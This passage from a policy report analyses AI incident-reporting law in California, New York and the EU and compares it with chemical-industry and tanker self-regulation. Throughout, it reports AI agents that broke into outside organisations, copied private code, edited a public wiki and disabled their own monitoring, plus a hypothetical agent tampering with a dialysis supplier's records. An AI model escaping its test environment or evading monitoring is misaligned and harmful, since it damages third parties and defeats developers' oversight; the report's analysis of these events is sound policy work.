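Snow's conclusion is defensible, but he gave it 16 days before OpenAI and its outside investigators published their reports. The public evidence of falsified records came later. It is unclear whether the Office has looked at the deception definition again. OpenAI's witness, John Lindsay, told the committees that "loss of control" has technical and legal meanings, and that he could not yet classify the incident.

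Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, asked whether the Office's new reporting portal had received any reports. Snow replied that the Office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic on the incidents, which did not answer the question. She had said earlier that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

Mission Local took her to mean the thresholds for reporting an incident. She may also have meant the size thresholds, since she had just said that no company met the law's thresholds when it passed, and she later listed computing power and spending alongside deaths and damage. If so, she was partly doubting whether the law yet applied to anyone. The law seems likely to apply to the largest developers in 2026, because OpenAI has said publicly that it complies with SB 53 and Anthropic has a separate framework for its requirements.

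Legislators have had trouble with the definition. Bauer-Kahan told the witnesses that a loss of control must threaten 50 people or $1 billion in damage, but the text requires only one death or injury. The committees' background paper, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), describes reportable incidents as those that cause death, injury or more than $1 billion in damage. It omits deception, the only kind that requires no harm, so an engineer who relied on it would not know to report a model that had disabled its own monitoring.

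Bauer-Kahan also made a good point in favour of voluntary action: the companies' public accounts, including the one OpenAI was preparing, would probably be more helpful than anything the state would receive under SB 53. She was right about the content, since OpenAI later published a detailed technical report, while the statute requires a "short and plain statement" that the public may never see. But the committees were judging voluntary disclosure by the companies that had disclosed something, and Google was still keeping its own model's break-ins from the public.

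### When a company's own promise becomes a legal duty

SB 53 also gives legal force to some promises that companies write for themselves. A large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company assesses dangerous capabilities, uses outside assessors, responds to critical safety incidents, and manages models that get around oversight when it uses them internally. The company decides what to say about each. If it breaks its framework, or makes a materially false or misleading statement about complying with it, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

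Suppose a developer's framework promises to notify every affected organisation within 72 hours of a critical safety incident, which SB 53 does not itself require. If staff take 29 days to send the notice, the attorney general can sue over the broken promise without showing that customers relied on it or that it misled them. This is a simpler case than the Federal Trade Commission would have to make.

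The company can avoid this risk quite easily. It can put the 72-hour promise in a blog post, since the framework only has to cover catastrophic risk, or it can promise notice "where appropriate" instead. It can also delete the deadline. The company must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days of a material change, but no official has to approve the change or the justification. Deleting the deadline would free the company from it in future but would not excuse an earlier breach.

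A watchdog group, the Midas Project, tried to use this provision within weeks of its taking effect. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the group accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without following its own framework. OpenAI had rated the model "High" for hacking ability. The Midas Project said the framework required special safeguards at that level to prevent the model from deceiving its developer or sabotaging research, and that OpenAI did not appear to have them in place.

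OpenAI denied breaking the law. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the extra safeguards applied only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It had set out this interpretation in the safety report it released with the model. OpenAI said its tests and experts had found no long-range autonomy, though it conceded that it had no definitive way to measure this ability. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker model had already topped benchmarks for autonomous work, and that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy group Encode, thought the wording was not ambiguous at all.

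SB 53 excuses a false statement that a company made in good faith and on reasonable grounds, but it has no such exception for failing to follow the framework. OpenAI might therefore be liable even if it honestly misread its own rule, although the attorney general could treat the violation as less severe. OpenAI also could not change the rule just by explaining it in a safety report, because a material change to the framework required it to publish a revised version and a justification. If the explanation was not a material change, OpenAI's reading has to follow from the original wording, which OpenAI itself had called ambiguous.

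The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating, and no public finding appears to have followed. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets". The law would require even less if a company could avoid a penalty by claiming that its own text was unclear.

Employees are the most likely to know when a company has broken its framework. SB 53 bars developers from punishing certain employees for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or their managers about a violation, or about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. If an employee shows that speaking up contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same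 action anyway.

SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments narrowed eligibility. The OpenAI staff on call on 27 June, who saw agents using an internal server to move through the network, might not have qualified. Other employees keep California's general protection for reporting violations of the law, but that would not help someone worried about an event that the company had no duty to report.

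### Whether to widen the reporting duty

A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services defended the law's limits, telling Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". This is reasonable, because an office that received a report of every compromised password could miss an important one.

*California's AI law works by staying narrow*, a commentary the free-market Reason Foundation published after Newsom signed the bill, argued that disclosure rules leave companies room to experiment and give the state evidence for later rules, whereas fixed technical requirements might address harms that never occur. It also warned that large developers' regular summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use could become a box-ticking exercise. Under the law, these are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that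 the company sets.

The commentary predates the break-ins, which weaken its case for this threshold. If the purpose of disclosure is to learn about new dangers early, the state should want to hear about the first autonomous break-ins, which the Office says SB 53 did not cover. A wider duty would not necessarily overwhelm the Office with reports. Attorney General Rob Bonta has counted 80 known incidents involving OpenAI, and even 100 reports a year would be about two a week.

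Reason also objected to the fixed computing threshold. It cited an estimate that the computing power needed to train an equally capable model halves every 16 months. At that rate, a model that needed 10^26 operations in January 2026 would need a quarter as many by September 2028, and its developer could fall outside the law.

From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update SB 53's definitions of "frontier model" and "frontier developer", but the law does not ask it to review the definition of a critical safety incident. A spokesperson for Newsom told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs", which is true of the companies it covers but not of the incidents they must report. Snow said the Office was evaluating the thresholds and would work with legislators if they needed to change.

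Wiener's position has shifted. In July he told KQED that SB 53 was strong, although he did not consider the work finished. By September he was telling Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face break-in, and he is probably right. That bill would have given developers 72 hours to report an incident to the attorney general. Its definition of an incident included a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. OpenAI could have disputed that condition, as it could dispute the "materially increased" risk in SB 53, but the event could have counted even if the model had deceived nobody.

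SB 1047 would also have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut a model down. Calvin argued that it would have let California start on mandatory audits and obliged companies to do more to prevent a loss of control. Newsom vetoed it, objecting that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security". SB 53 still applies only to models above a very high computing threshold. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that legislators had weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry.

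Two members of Congress who had opposed SB 1047, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, told Mission Local they did not regret it. Khanna thought the federal government should regulate the training method behind the incident. Congress has not done so, which makes his argument a weaker reason for California to wait.

OpenAI's leadership had opposed SB 1047, but on 21 August 2026, a month after acknowledging the Hugging Face break-in, the company asked California to strengthen SB 53. *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026) reports that it was the first major AI developer to do so. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes the company's request for "monitoring of frontier models under training or evaluation for potential serious incidents". OpenAI defined such incidents as conduct that could bypass a third party's security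 controls and compromise its confidential information. It also asked for stronger protections against models getting around a developer's internal security.

The proposal would fill a gap, since OpenAI had not used its own monitoring software on the tests that went wrong. But as quoted, it would require developers only to monitor their agents, not to report what they find. A developer could record its agents breaking into a company and still have no obligation to tell the state or the victim. The definition would cover the Hugging Face incident, in which agents took private code, but probably not the takeover of the German wiki, because anyone could edit the site and the agents had few security controls to bypass.

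No amendment appears to have become law. OpenAI made its request only ten days before that year's deadline for the legislature to pass bills.

The most detailed advice on making the present law work came in November in *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), which Ziosi wrote with Scott Singer and others for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The report describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for future policy. Companies design their own ways of managing risk and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies check their claims. The report concludes that California still needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. It also considers how detailed company frameworks should be and how officials should sort incoming reports.

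This is a fair account of the law's purpose, but so far the state relies much more on trust than on verification. SB 53 requires no outside audit. Developers must only describe how they use third parties, and they decide what to describe. Expertise is also scarce. Since working on the Carnegie report, one of its writers has joined the Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and a member of its advisory group has joined OpenAI.

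### The attorney general's lawsuit

Bonta had begun building an AI accountability programme by February, according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). In September he announced a formal investigation into the Hugging Face incident. At the start of October he served a subpoena on OpenAI as part of a broader inquiry into its cybersecurity incidents, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026).

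On 16 November Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, the suit alleges that OpenAI failed to secure and monitor its tests, creating a public nuisance and violating the Unfair Competition Law. CBS and the Associated Press mention no claim under SB 53. The suit therefore appears to rest on general laws that are not specific to AI.

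Those laws could require more of OpenAI than SB 53 does. Bonta wants the court to order the company to monitor its models, secure its test environments, and give up any profits from the practices he objects to. He also seeks civil penalties of $2,500 per violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). The total would depend on how the court counts violations, and it would take 400 of them to equal one maximum penalty under SB 53.

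OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI developer has found, and that it had made an extensive and transparent effort to address the problem. It has a point about disclosure, since the complaint uses its October report about agents that could disable monitoring and research it published a month later. Companies deciding how much to disclose will notice this. But Bonta also alleges that OpenAI's safety promises were deceptive, and a state can hardly ignore evidence of that just because the company published it.

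Even if California wins, the case will have begun almost four months after the break-in became public. A lawsuit can punish OpenAI and change how it runs its tests, but it is too slow to warn other companies while agents are still in their systems. SB 53 could have helped warn them if its definition had been wider and the Office had used its power to pass reports to other agencies.

### New York and Illinois

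New York's RAISE Act will give developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California gives them 15 days. New York's period can also start earlier, because it begins once a developer has good reason to believe an incident has occurred, whereas California's begins only when the developer discovers one. Counting from 20 July, when OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face break-in, the deadline would have been 23 July in New York and 4 August in California.

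Neither law would replace the audits that SB 1047 would have required. In New York, large developers review their own frameworks each year. Illinois has passed SB 315. Snow told the August hearing that the New York and Illinois acts were "very similar" to SB 53, and the Carnegie report also counts them among the laws SB 53 inspired.

A shorter deadline makes no difference if an event is not reportable. If officials in New York and Illinois interpret "critical safety incident" as narrowly as California's Office of Emergency Services did in August, a developer whose agent copies a company's private files without injuring anyone will not have to report it in any of the three states.

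## The EU AI Act's serious-incident duty and its voluntary code

The EU AI Act requires the companies behind the most capable AI models to report serious incidents, and a voluntary code of practice sets out how. Under these rules, a company may have to report a break-in to a regulator within five days even if nobody was hurt. As of July 2025, only the EU and China had made incident reporting compulsory for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*.

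### A compulsory duty and an optional method

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers, the companies that put a model on the EU market, to track, document and report serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay". The reports go to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, and where appropriate to national authorities. The article applies only to models with "systemic risk", the potential to cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes a model has this risk if training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

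The Act doesn't specify how long an "undue delay" is, but the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio et al., 2025) sets deadlines in days. The Commission appointed Samwald, Bengio and the other independent experts who led the drafting of the code's safety and security chapter.

Signing the code is optional. According to the law firm AKD in *General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories get less paperwork and more legal certainty than companies that prove their compliance some other way. Article 55 lets a company rely on the code to show compliance until the EU adopts a formal technical standard. The standard will offer stronger protection than the code because companies that follow it will be legally presumed to comply.

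A company that refuses to sign must satisfy the Commission that its own methods are adequate. The Commission's guidelines suggest comparing those methods with the code, so the code is a standard of comparison even for companies that rejected it. Signatories are bound by Article 55 rather than by the code, and a broken commitment is evidence that they have breached that article. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, therefore slightly overstates the code's force when it describes the commitments as binding on signatories.

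The signatories on the Commission's list include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which is the chapter that covers incidents. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, objected that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

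Meta therefore has to report serious incidents without undue delay, but it isn't bound by the code's deadlines. If one of its models broke into a European company's systems, Meta could argue that a report three weeks later involved no undue delay, whereas Google has promised to report a serious breach within five days.

### What companies must report, and by when

The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to death or serious harm to a person's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment (DLA Piper, 2025). The definition sets no minimum number of victims or financial threshold, while California's law counts property damage only above $1 billion.

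The code's deadlines run from the day a company becomes aware of its model's involvement.

| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the theft of model weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

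The company must send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that.

A company has more time to report a death than a cyberattack, presumably because officials may still be able to limit an attack in progress. BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* attributes the two-day and five-day limits to the Act, but Article 55 contains no figures. The Act sets deadlines similar to the code's for high-risk AI systems, such as those that employers use to screen job applicants, but it has no separate deadline for cyberattacks, so the five-day limit comes from the code.

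The reports must cover the timeline, the harm, the people affected, the chain of events, the model's role, the corrective action and the root cause, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). They contain much more than California's short description. But the company sends them to officials, and neither Article 55 nor these reporting steps require it to tell victims.

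Signatories must also look for incidents by following media reports, research papers and incident databases, and by giving users and other outsiders a clear way to report problems. According to act legal, this is because early signs of an incident are often scattered and easily lost by the time a company learns that something has gone wrong. The Hugging Face case fits this pattern, because outside investigators received almost no data from before 7 July. A company that never searches its records would struggle to show that it had kept this promise.

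### Whether a break-in during testing counts

Suppose the hypothetical dialysis supplier is in Belgium, and the agent that changed its delivery dates and copied its customer list was running on an unreleased model. The developer's duty to report this depends first on whether the Act applies to the test, and then on whether the harm is serious.

The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Küsters, of the think tank Centre for European Policy, concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that this exemption probably puts the Hugging Face break-in outside the reporting rules. But the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear how this limit applies to a model that escapes from a supposedly sealed environment. An accidental escape does not fit the Act's definition of real-world testing, which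 describes a planned exercise to collect data outside a laboratory.

A Commission official has taken a middle position. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes the official as saying that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act applies if a model gets out and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. This is a sensible reading, because the exemption is meant to protect experiments and nobody at the supplier agreed to take part in one. An explanatory passage at the start of the Act also mentions serious incidents caused by a model's development, as well as by its use. However, the exemption itself does not contain the official's rule, and a court might not accept it.

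It is harder for a developer to claim that it was testing a model before release if the model is already on sale. The small-business association DIGITAL SME points out in *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the attack, had already been released in Europe. OpenAI could argue that it was testing a different version, with some safeguards switched off. The case may therefore be a limited guide to incidents involving unreleased models. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident but that companies may not have to report future ones.

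If the Act applies, the developer has to judge the harm. Patients could suffer serious harm if a changed delivery date left their clinic without dialysis supplies, and the word "indirectly" would cover that. The case for a serious incident is much weaker if the supplier notices the change in time. The customer list might involve a breach of data-protection law if it names individuals. For property, the Commission's draft guidance on high-risk systems considers how important the damaged property is and whether the damage is permanent, according to Taylor Wessing (2025). That guidance does not govern Article 55, but by the same reasoning, the loss of a database that the supplier could restore in an afternoon would probably not count as serious harm to property.

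The code's category of a serious cybersecurity breach fits the break-in much better, but it is not one of the four harms in the Act. A developer that signed the code would have trouble denying that it had promised to report the break-in, while one that did not sign could argue that the code added a kind of incident that the law does not include.

Suppose an alert on 1 March shows the agent connecting to an unfamiliar address, and on 4 March an engineer confirms that the address belongs to the supplier. Counting five days from the confirmation, the report is due on 9 March. But the code also counts a reasonable suspicion that the model was responsible, so the AI Office could argue that the alert was enough and the report was due on 6 March. If nobody read the alert until May, the developer could say that it became aware only then, but it would have to explain how that fits its promise to track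 incidents.

If the supplier were in Brazil, the developer might have nothing to report, because Article 55 doesn't specify where the harm must occur and the Commission official's test depends on whether the EU market is affected. This is probably why reports of the EU's inquiries have not described OpenAI's delay in telling Australia about the Medicare portal as a breach of the Act.

### Which incidents reached the AI Office

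OpenAI notified the Commission of the Hugging Face break-in within three days of connecting its agents to the attack. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed the notification on 23 July, according to EFE's *Bruselas dice que tiene «buena colaboración» con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético*. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reported that officials later said both OpenAI and Anthropic had briefed them before going public. OpenAI met the code's five-day limit, counted from 20 July, at a time when the Commission could not yet fine it for missing the deadline. Anthropic found its three break-ins on 24 July and published them on 30 July, so if it briefed officials only on the day of publication, it was a day late.

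The record for other incidents is worse.

| Incident | What the AI Office received |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | A notification by 23 July |
| Anthropic, three organisations | A briefing before 30 July; the exact date and form are unclear |
| OpenAI, RubyGems | No formal report by 18 September |
| OpenAI, German wiki | Accounts conflict |
| Google, three companies | Unclear; Google said only that it had notified authorities |
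| Meta, one company | Unclear |

RubyGems is a registry where programmers share code. Independent researchers revealed in September that OpenAI's agents had targeted it in May, and a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no incident report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to collect public information, and that it could not confirm they had tried to exploit a flaw. If that is right, there was probably no serious incident to report.

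Regnier confirmed on 7 September that OpenAI had filed an incident report, and ABC Color (*Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web*, 2026) and other outlets took him to mean a report on the wiki incident. Eleven days later, Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had not reported that incident. Regnier's quoted words do not name the incident, so he may have been referring to the Hugging Face notification.

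The wiki case shows that the word "serious" is open to interpretation. The site is German, so the EU connection is clear, but nobody was hurt and a volunteer could delete the pages. Euractiv suggested that OpenAI might be reading the duty narrowly. That is plausible, but the Act's wording allows a narrow reading.

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said in November that companies had filed incident reports but that her officials still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

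### Enforcement since 2 August 2026

The duty to report has applied since August 2025, with extra time for models already on the market, but the Commission gained the power to enforce it only on 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, access a model to test it, and order a recall, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). It can also fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) explains. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum is €600 million, about 200 times the largest fine under New York's RAISE Act.

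The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. One went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies and covered copyright and training data. Some reports combined the two, giving the impression that the Commission was questioning 30 companies about safety. A company that sends incorrect, incomplete or misleading information can be fined for that alone.

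OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office judged these documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), which cites a Euronews report from 14 October. On 6 November it asked them how many incidents had occurred, which models were responsible and which incidents had happened in Europe. The second round suggests that the earlier reports and replies did not answer these basic questions, or that the Commission did not trust them to be complete.

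As of December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have fined any developer under these rules or found one in breach. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. The proceedings would take time, because the Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, in force since 10 August, lets companies inspect the case file and respond in writing to preliminary findings.

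According to Bloomberg's sources, the Commission could treat the break-ins as failures to assess risk during internal research. This would avoid some of the argument about what counts as a serious incident, because Article 55 separately requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks. The exemption for testing could still apply, and the companies would presumably raise it first.

Victims have little part in enforcement. The AI Office's general complaints tool excludes the obligations on general-purpose models, Help Net Security reports. A separate channel covers those obligations but accepts complaints only from companies that build products on the model. The Belgian dialysis supplier could use neither. An engineer at the developer could report the break-in anonymously through the whistleblower tool, which is probably the AI Office's best chance of learning about an incident the developer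 had decided to keep quiet.

### Industry's objections and the Commission's answers

The complaint about vagueness is the most persuasive. DLA Piper notes that the Act leaves many terms in its definition of a serious incident undefined or loosely described, and that companies have widely criticised this. The Commission has issued draft guidance for high-risk systems and a reporting template, but neither settles how bad a break-in must be before Article 55 applies. This uncertainty hurts industry, but it also suits companies that would prefer not to report.

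Companies also object to the cost. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked the Commission to pause application of the Act for two years, but the Commission refused to delay the rules for general-purpose models. Mistral then signed the code. This objection is stronger for testing and documentation than for incident reports, which cost little for a company with few incidents. For a company with many, the main expense is probably searching its records, and OpenAI was already paying for such a search without an EU order.

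A developer might also fear that a report describing an unfixed flaw would reach a competitor or an attacker. The Act requires the Commission and national authorities to protect trade secrets and other confidential information, and the Commission does not publish the reports. A leak is still possible, especially if several authorities receive the same report. But the attackers in these cases were the developers' own agents, and withholding the report would not protect a victim whose server still had the flaw.

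Companies may worry most about what the Commission does with a report. Filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal, but Article 55 does not bar the Commission from acting on what it learns. The Commission reportedly plans to investigate OpenAI and Anthropic, which both told it about break-ins before the public knew. It has announced no similar plan for Google or Meta, although Punto Informatico reports that Virkkunen mentioned incidents at both in a speech in October. Investigating only the companies that came forward would give the others a reason to interpret "serious" narrowly.

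## Evidence from chemical plants, oil tankers and data breaches

Rules on AI incidents are too new for anyone to have measured whether legal force makes companies behave better, but other industries have decades of experience with both voluntary promises and legal requirements. American chemical companies promised in 1989 to run their plants more responsibly, with no real penalty for failing. Tanker owners promised in 1969 to pay for cleaning up their oil spills, and backed the promise with a contract and insurance. Since 2003, American states have required companies to tell people when somebody steals their personal data.

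### Responsible Care, a promise without penalties

In December 1984, gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the public blamed the whole industry. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that the share of people with a favourable opinion of chemical companies fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The industry's main US trade association responded with a programme called Responsible Care, which every member had to adopt, though a company could avoid it by staying out of the association.

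The programme had ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices between them. Under one principle, which resembles what AI companies now promise about incidents, members were to "report promptly to officials, employees, customers and the public" any information on chemical hazards. But the codes listed activities for companies to carry out without specifying the results. The pollution code called for "ongoing reduction" of waste but gave no amount, so a company could in theory comply by saving office paper.

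Each member graded itself once a year, and its chief executive signed the form. The association's policy was to expel companies that persistently ignored the programme, but it had expelled none by the time King and Lenox wrote. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

King and Lenox used the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal database of emissions that plants must report by law. They followed 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. There were 130 member companies in 1990 and 160 by 1996. The researchers weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same industry.

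The companies that joined tended to be dirtier than others in their sector, and after 1990 they also improved more slowly than their competitors. In one calculation, non-members' annual rate of emissions cuts rose by about 11 percentage points after the programme began, while members' rose by about two. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade, so a member could truthfully advertise a large reduction that its membership had not caused.

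When King and Lenox looked only at changes within each company, the gap between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. That test relies only on the few companies that joined or left during the period, so it could easily miss a real effect. The gap may also partly reflect members reporting their emissions more carefully than others did. King and Lenox are most confident in the modest conclusion that the programme did not make its members improve faster.

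A bigger difficulty is that companies chose whether to join. If those with the hardest problems joined to get help, they would look bad even if the programme was helping them. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) dealt with this by using facts about a company's other plants to predict whether it would join. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gave the example of Dow Chemical. Local pressure over a plant in New Jersey might lead Dow to join, but would not by itself change what a Dow plant emits in Louisiana. If emissions in Louisiana change once Dow has joined, the programme is more likely to be the cause. The method assumes that Dow doesn't copy cleaner technology from one plant to the other.

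The study covered 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001. Plants owned by members released 15.9% more toxicity-weighted pollution than equivalent plants owned by non-members. Emissions across all the plants were falling by about 4% a year, so the difference equals roughly four years of reductions. The size of the effect is uncertain because the draft, which covered fewer plants, found an increase only in some versions of the calculation. Neither the draft nor the final study found that membership cut pollution on average.

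King and Lenox suggest that a safety programme could make companies pollute more because membership works as a smoke screen, making careful and careless companies look alike to outsiders. Some evidence suggests that members gained from this. Li and Khanna (2018), in *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?*, found that members had fewer planned government inspections than non-members, and possibly more lenient ones. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that one company's accident did less harm to other chemical companies after the programme began. The industry's reputation had improved, whether or not its plants had become safer. When inspectors visit a company less often because it has signed a pledge, they lose the best way to find out whether it is keeping that pledge.

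### Accidents, and what certification changed

Responsible Care did better on accidents, which are more relevant to AI incidents than routine emissions are. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, compared 2,963 plants over the same years, again allowing for companies' choice to join. Membership reduced accidents by 2.99 per 100 plants a year, or 69.3%. When they matched each member's plant with a similar non-member plant, the reduction was only 0.66 per 100. They estimated that even this smaller reduction would save $180 million a year.

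The same companies in the same programme apparently had fewer accidents but no less pollution. The most likely explanation is self-interest, because an explosion can kill a company's own workers and stop its production, whereas its emissions mostly harm people who live downwind. If so, a voluntary promise works best where the company would suffer from breaking it.

Members did badly at keeping their promise to be open with the public. In 1992 the Public Interest Research Group, an activist organisation, telephoned 192 plants in the programme to ask nine questions about their policies. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) reports that 58% responded and 17% of those answered every question, or about one in ten of the plants called. The association introduced reviews by industry peers in 1996. When the activists repeated the survey two years later, only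 25% of plants were willing and able to give the information.

In 2002 the association then approved what its critics had been asking for, compulsory certification by outside auditors, to begin in 2005. Every member had to pass by the end of 2007 and renew its certificate every three years. This was close to the outside auditing that AI companies promised in the White House Accord, and it lasted long enough for researchers to measure its effects.

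Two studies found no statistically significant effect from adding third-party certification to a voluntary program for chemical plants. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and compared emissions at member and non-member plants before and after certification was introduced. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) made the same comparison for accidents at 1,136 plants.

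The accident result is easier to excuse than the pollution result. In their 2014 draft, Li and colleagues found that members no longer had significantly fewer accidents than other companies between 1995 and 2010. Either the early gains had worn off or the rest of the industry had caught up. If the industry had caught up, auditors had little left to improve. That explanation does not work for pollution, because members had been doing no better than other companies.

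The auditors certified management systems, meaning the procedures a company uses to plan, check and correct its work. A plant can have excellent procedures for reviewing its emissions and still emit as much as before. The audits planned under the White House Accord have the same weakness.

Outside checks can still help. Li and colleagues cite studies in which plants certified under ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, improved. A stronger example is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which American operators set up after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. Joseph Rees, who wrote its history, judged it highly successful. It had few members, and government regulation reduced competition between them. The institute also had a regulator behind it. King and Lenox report that it twice passed its findings on a plant to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission,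 which then had the power to inspect, and that the commission ordered a shutdown in one case. Andrew King later wrote in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes combine impartial checks with pressure from outside organisations or the threat of government regulation. Responsible Care eventually added outside auditors, but it still had no regulator like the commission to support it.

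### How tanker owners bound themselves

On 18 March 1967 the supertanker Torrey Canyon ran aground off Cornwall and lost its entire cargo of crude oil, which fouled the coasts of England, the Channel Islands and Brittany. The law on who should pay was unclear, and claimants got money only after long proceedings. Seven oil companies, including BP, Esso and Shell, drew up the Tanker Owners Voluntary Agreement Concerning Liability for Oil Pollution (TOVALOP) while governments negotiated a treaty.

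Each owner promised to remove any oil its tanker spilled or repay governments for reasonable clean-up costs. Nobody had to prove that the owner was at fault. ITOPF's *Celebrating 50 years* (2018), a history by the federation that the owners created to run the scheme, says that claimants could therefore be paid without going to court. No AI company has made a comparable promise to the organisations its agents break into.

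Joining TOVALOP was voluntary, but an owner that joined signed a contract with the other members. It also had to insure itself against the new liability, usually through a P&I club, a mutual insurer run by shipowners. The clubs agreed to cover TOVALOP claims, so money was available even if an owner had lost its only ship. The federation checked that tankers were eligible and issued certificates, which some ports required for entry. Oil companies that hired tankers also commonly asked for membership. An owner who stayed out of TOVALOP could therefore lose business, whereas a chemical company outside Responsible Care lost very little.

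The scheme covered half the world's tanker tonnage when it took effect in October 1969, and 80% six months later. *TOVALOP/CRISTAL* (1977), a conference paper from the federation, put coverage at 98% of the tanker fleet outside the communist countries. No study of TOVALOP is as rigorous as those on Responsible Care, and one would be hard to design because almost nobody was left outside the scheme for comparison. Most of what is known about how well it worked comes from the federation.

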